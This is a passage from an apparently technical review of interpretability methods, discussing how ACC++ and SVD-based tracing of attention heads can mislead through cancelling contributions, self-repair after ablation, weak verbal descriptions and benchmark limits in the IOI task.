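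However, the head's response to a query direction also depends on the keys in the prompt. Suppose a head has two singular values of 1, "Mary" has the key coordinates (1, 1), and the only competing token has (0, 0). An upstream component writes 20 along $u_1$ and −20 along $u_2$. These amounts cancel in the score for "Mary" and add nothing to the other score, so the component as a whole has no effect on this attention decision. But removing only what it wrote along $u_1$ would lower the score for "Mary" by 20, and ACC++ could list that part as a cause.

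This has the same form as the dormant-pathway problem. With these keys, the head ignores the query direction (1, −1), which contains everything the component wrote. It responds to (1, 1), in which the component wrote nothing. The singular direction $u_1$ is an equal mixture of the two:

$$(1,\ 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1,\ {-1}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1,\ 1)$$

Short prompts allow many such cases. With 15 source tokens, the attention weights depend on only 14 differences between scores, so at least 50 of the head's 64 query dimensions have no effect on its attention at that token. A singular direction can lie partly in those dimensions.

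The head's behaviour on other prompts determines whether the selected signal is misleading. If other keys respond to $u_1$ and not to $u_2$, the component may write two useful signals that happen to cancel on this prompt. Researchers can check for cancellation without running the model again, because the ACC++ table already contains the component's contribution along every direction. There is less reason to think a component is a cause if its total contribution is close to zero.

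Steering along a singular direction is also risky because it can set an output to a value that the head never produces, whereas ACC and ACC++ subtract only what a component wrote. Steering can therefore activate a direction that the head may be able to read but that is inactive on ordinary prompts. Deleting the corresponding term from the weights is better evidence of what the model normally uses a channel for, since steering shows what the channel can do.

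### Self-repair after ablation

A dormant pathway can also hide a real cause. When researchers remove a component, later components may take over some of its work, an effect called self-repair. As Makelov and colleagues note, McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that self-repair can make patching miss components that normally matter. GPT-2's backup name mover heads are one example.

Suppose a head normally contributes 2 points to a logit difference of 3.5. If backup heads add 1.8 points when it is removed, the difference falls only to 3.3. The ablation then measures a drop of 0.2 points, a tenth of the head's normal contribution.

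Layer normalisation can produce a weaker version of this effect without any backup heads, because it rescales the residual stream before the model computes its answer. If removing a head's output shortens the residual stream vector from length 10 to length 9, normalisation makes everything else in it about 11% stronger.

Self-repair can hide a signal's importance when researchers edit the signal and then run the later layers. For example, an edit that stops head 9.9 from attending to "Mary" could leave the answer almost unchanged because heads in layers 10 and 11 compensate for the change. A small change in the answer is therefore weak evidence that a signal was unimportant. Self-repair does not affect the attention test in ACC++, which recalculates one head's attention weights while keeping the rest of its input fixed.

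Freezing later components helps separate a signal's direct effect from this compensation. Kamath and colleagues did part of this in Claude by freezing other heads' attention patterns. Running an edit with and without freezing would show how much the rest of the model compensates.

### What the other checks can detect

Agreement with a published circuit mainly tests whether a method finds the same components and connections. It doesn't test the directions, because a method could find the right heads through the wrong directions and still get the same score. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the 2022 IOI circuit has known gaps.

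Random-direction controls help rule out general damage, but they would not have exposed the misleading direction in feedforward layer 8. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions captures, on average, about 0.03% of the squared difference between two activations, so almost any trained direction will seem effective by comparison. Patching the whole layer was a better check. For a singular direction, a good control would remove an equally large part of the vector along another direction that the head can read.

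Verbal descriptions are much weaker evidence than interventions. Franco and colleagues told the model that wrote the ACC++ descriptions to decline unless it was more than 90% certain. It declined for fewer than 1% of signals in each of the three models studied, but many signals then failed the significance test, including most of those in Gemma. Whether the model gave a description was therefore a poor guide to whether the description would hold up.

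Those results also don't directly apply to the "second item" description. For the detailed traces, Franco and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash instead of the model from the large-scale evaluation, because they wanted the best descriptions for a few prompts. Claude then helped them pick out the main signals for the figures. They provide interactive versions with the supporting passages, so readers can check these choices.

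The search for example passages can also mix opposite features, because it ranks token pairs by multiplying the destination token's coordinate along one direction by the source token's coordinate along the paired direction. Two large negative numbers produce the same high score as two large positive ones. If positive values meant "second" and negative values meant "first", two matching first items could rank as highly as two matching second items. The examples that Franco and colleagues print for the signal to 9.9 all seem to involve second items, but other descriptions could mix opposite features. Sorting the passages by sign before describing them would be an easy improvement.

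### Benchmarks and independent tests

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark from 2025, compares several choices of basis. One test measures how well a method can locate a variable from a proposed algorithm inside a model. DAS performed best, and SAE features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the hidden vectors. DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions on the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses to score methods. But the SAE result is a good reason not to assume that a learned list of features is closer to the variables a model uses than ordinary coordinates are.

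*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which builds on MIB, reports further gains from low-dimensional and nonlinear projections. The gains from low-dimensional projections are compatible with narrow channels, while those from nonlinear projections suggest that straight directions may miss part of some variables. Neither result shows how good the singular directions of QK matrices are, because MIB's masks don't cover them.

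Wu and colleagues, who helped develop DAS, independently replicated the DAS results on name order fairly closely. They used the same model and prompt-generating procedure as Makelov and colleagues. They got about 70% in the residual stream, compared with Makelov and colleagues' 74.8%, and about 4% in feedforward layer 8, compared with 4.2%. This agreement is especially useful because the two groups interpret the results so differently.

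The outside support for SVD tracing is less direct. Franco and Crovella co-wrote the 2024 tracing paper, the ACC and ACC++ papers, and the study of singular vector–feature alignment. Merullo and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues worked separately and found meaningful singular directions in some of the same heads, but they did not repeat the traces. A less favourable outside result comes from *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, which found concentration even in random heads.

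Most of this work, including the dispute over dormant pathways, also relies on IOI. The task made the comparison on head 9.9 possible, but the ACC++ traces showed that the circuits for IOI group differently in different models. In mGPT, they split first by name order and then by language. A detailed account of GPT-2's name movers may therefore not apply to another model, even on the same task.

The belief-tracking stories that Prakash and colleagues used with Llama-3-70B would be a good test outside this setting. The lookback hypothesis from that work already predicts which tokens certain heads should attend to and roughly where the pointer should be. A separate group could trace those heads with ACC++ and measure how closely the signals it finds match the subspace that Prakash and colleagues learned from activations. Swapping only those signals between stories would show whether they control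 the answer as well as the attention.
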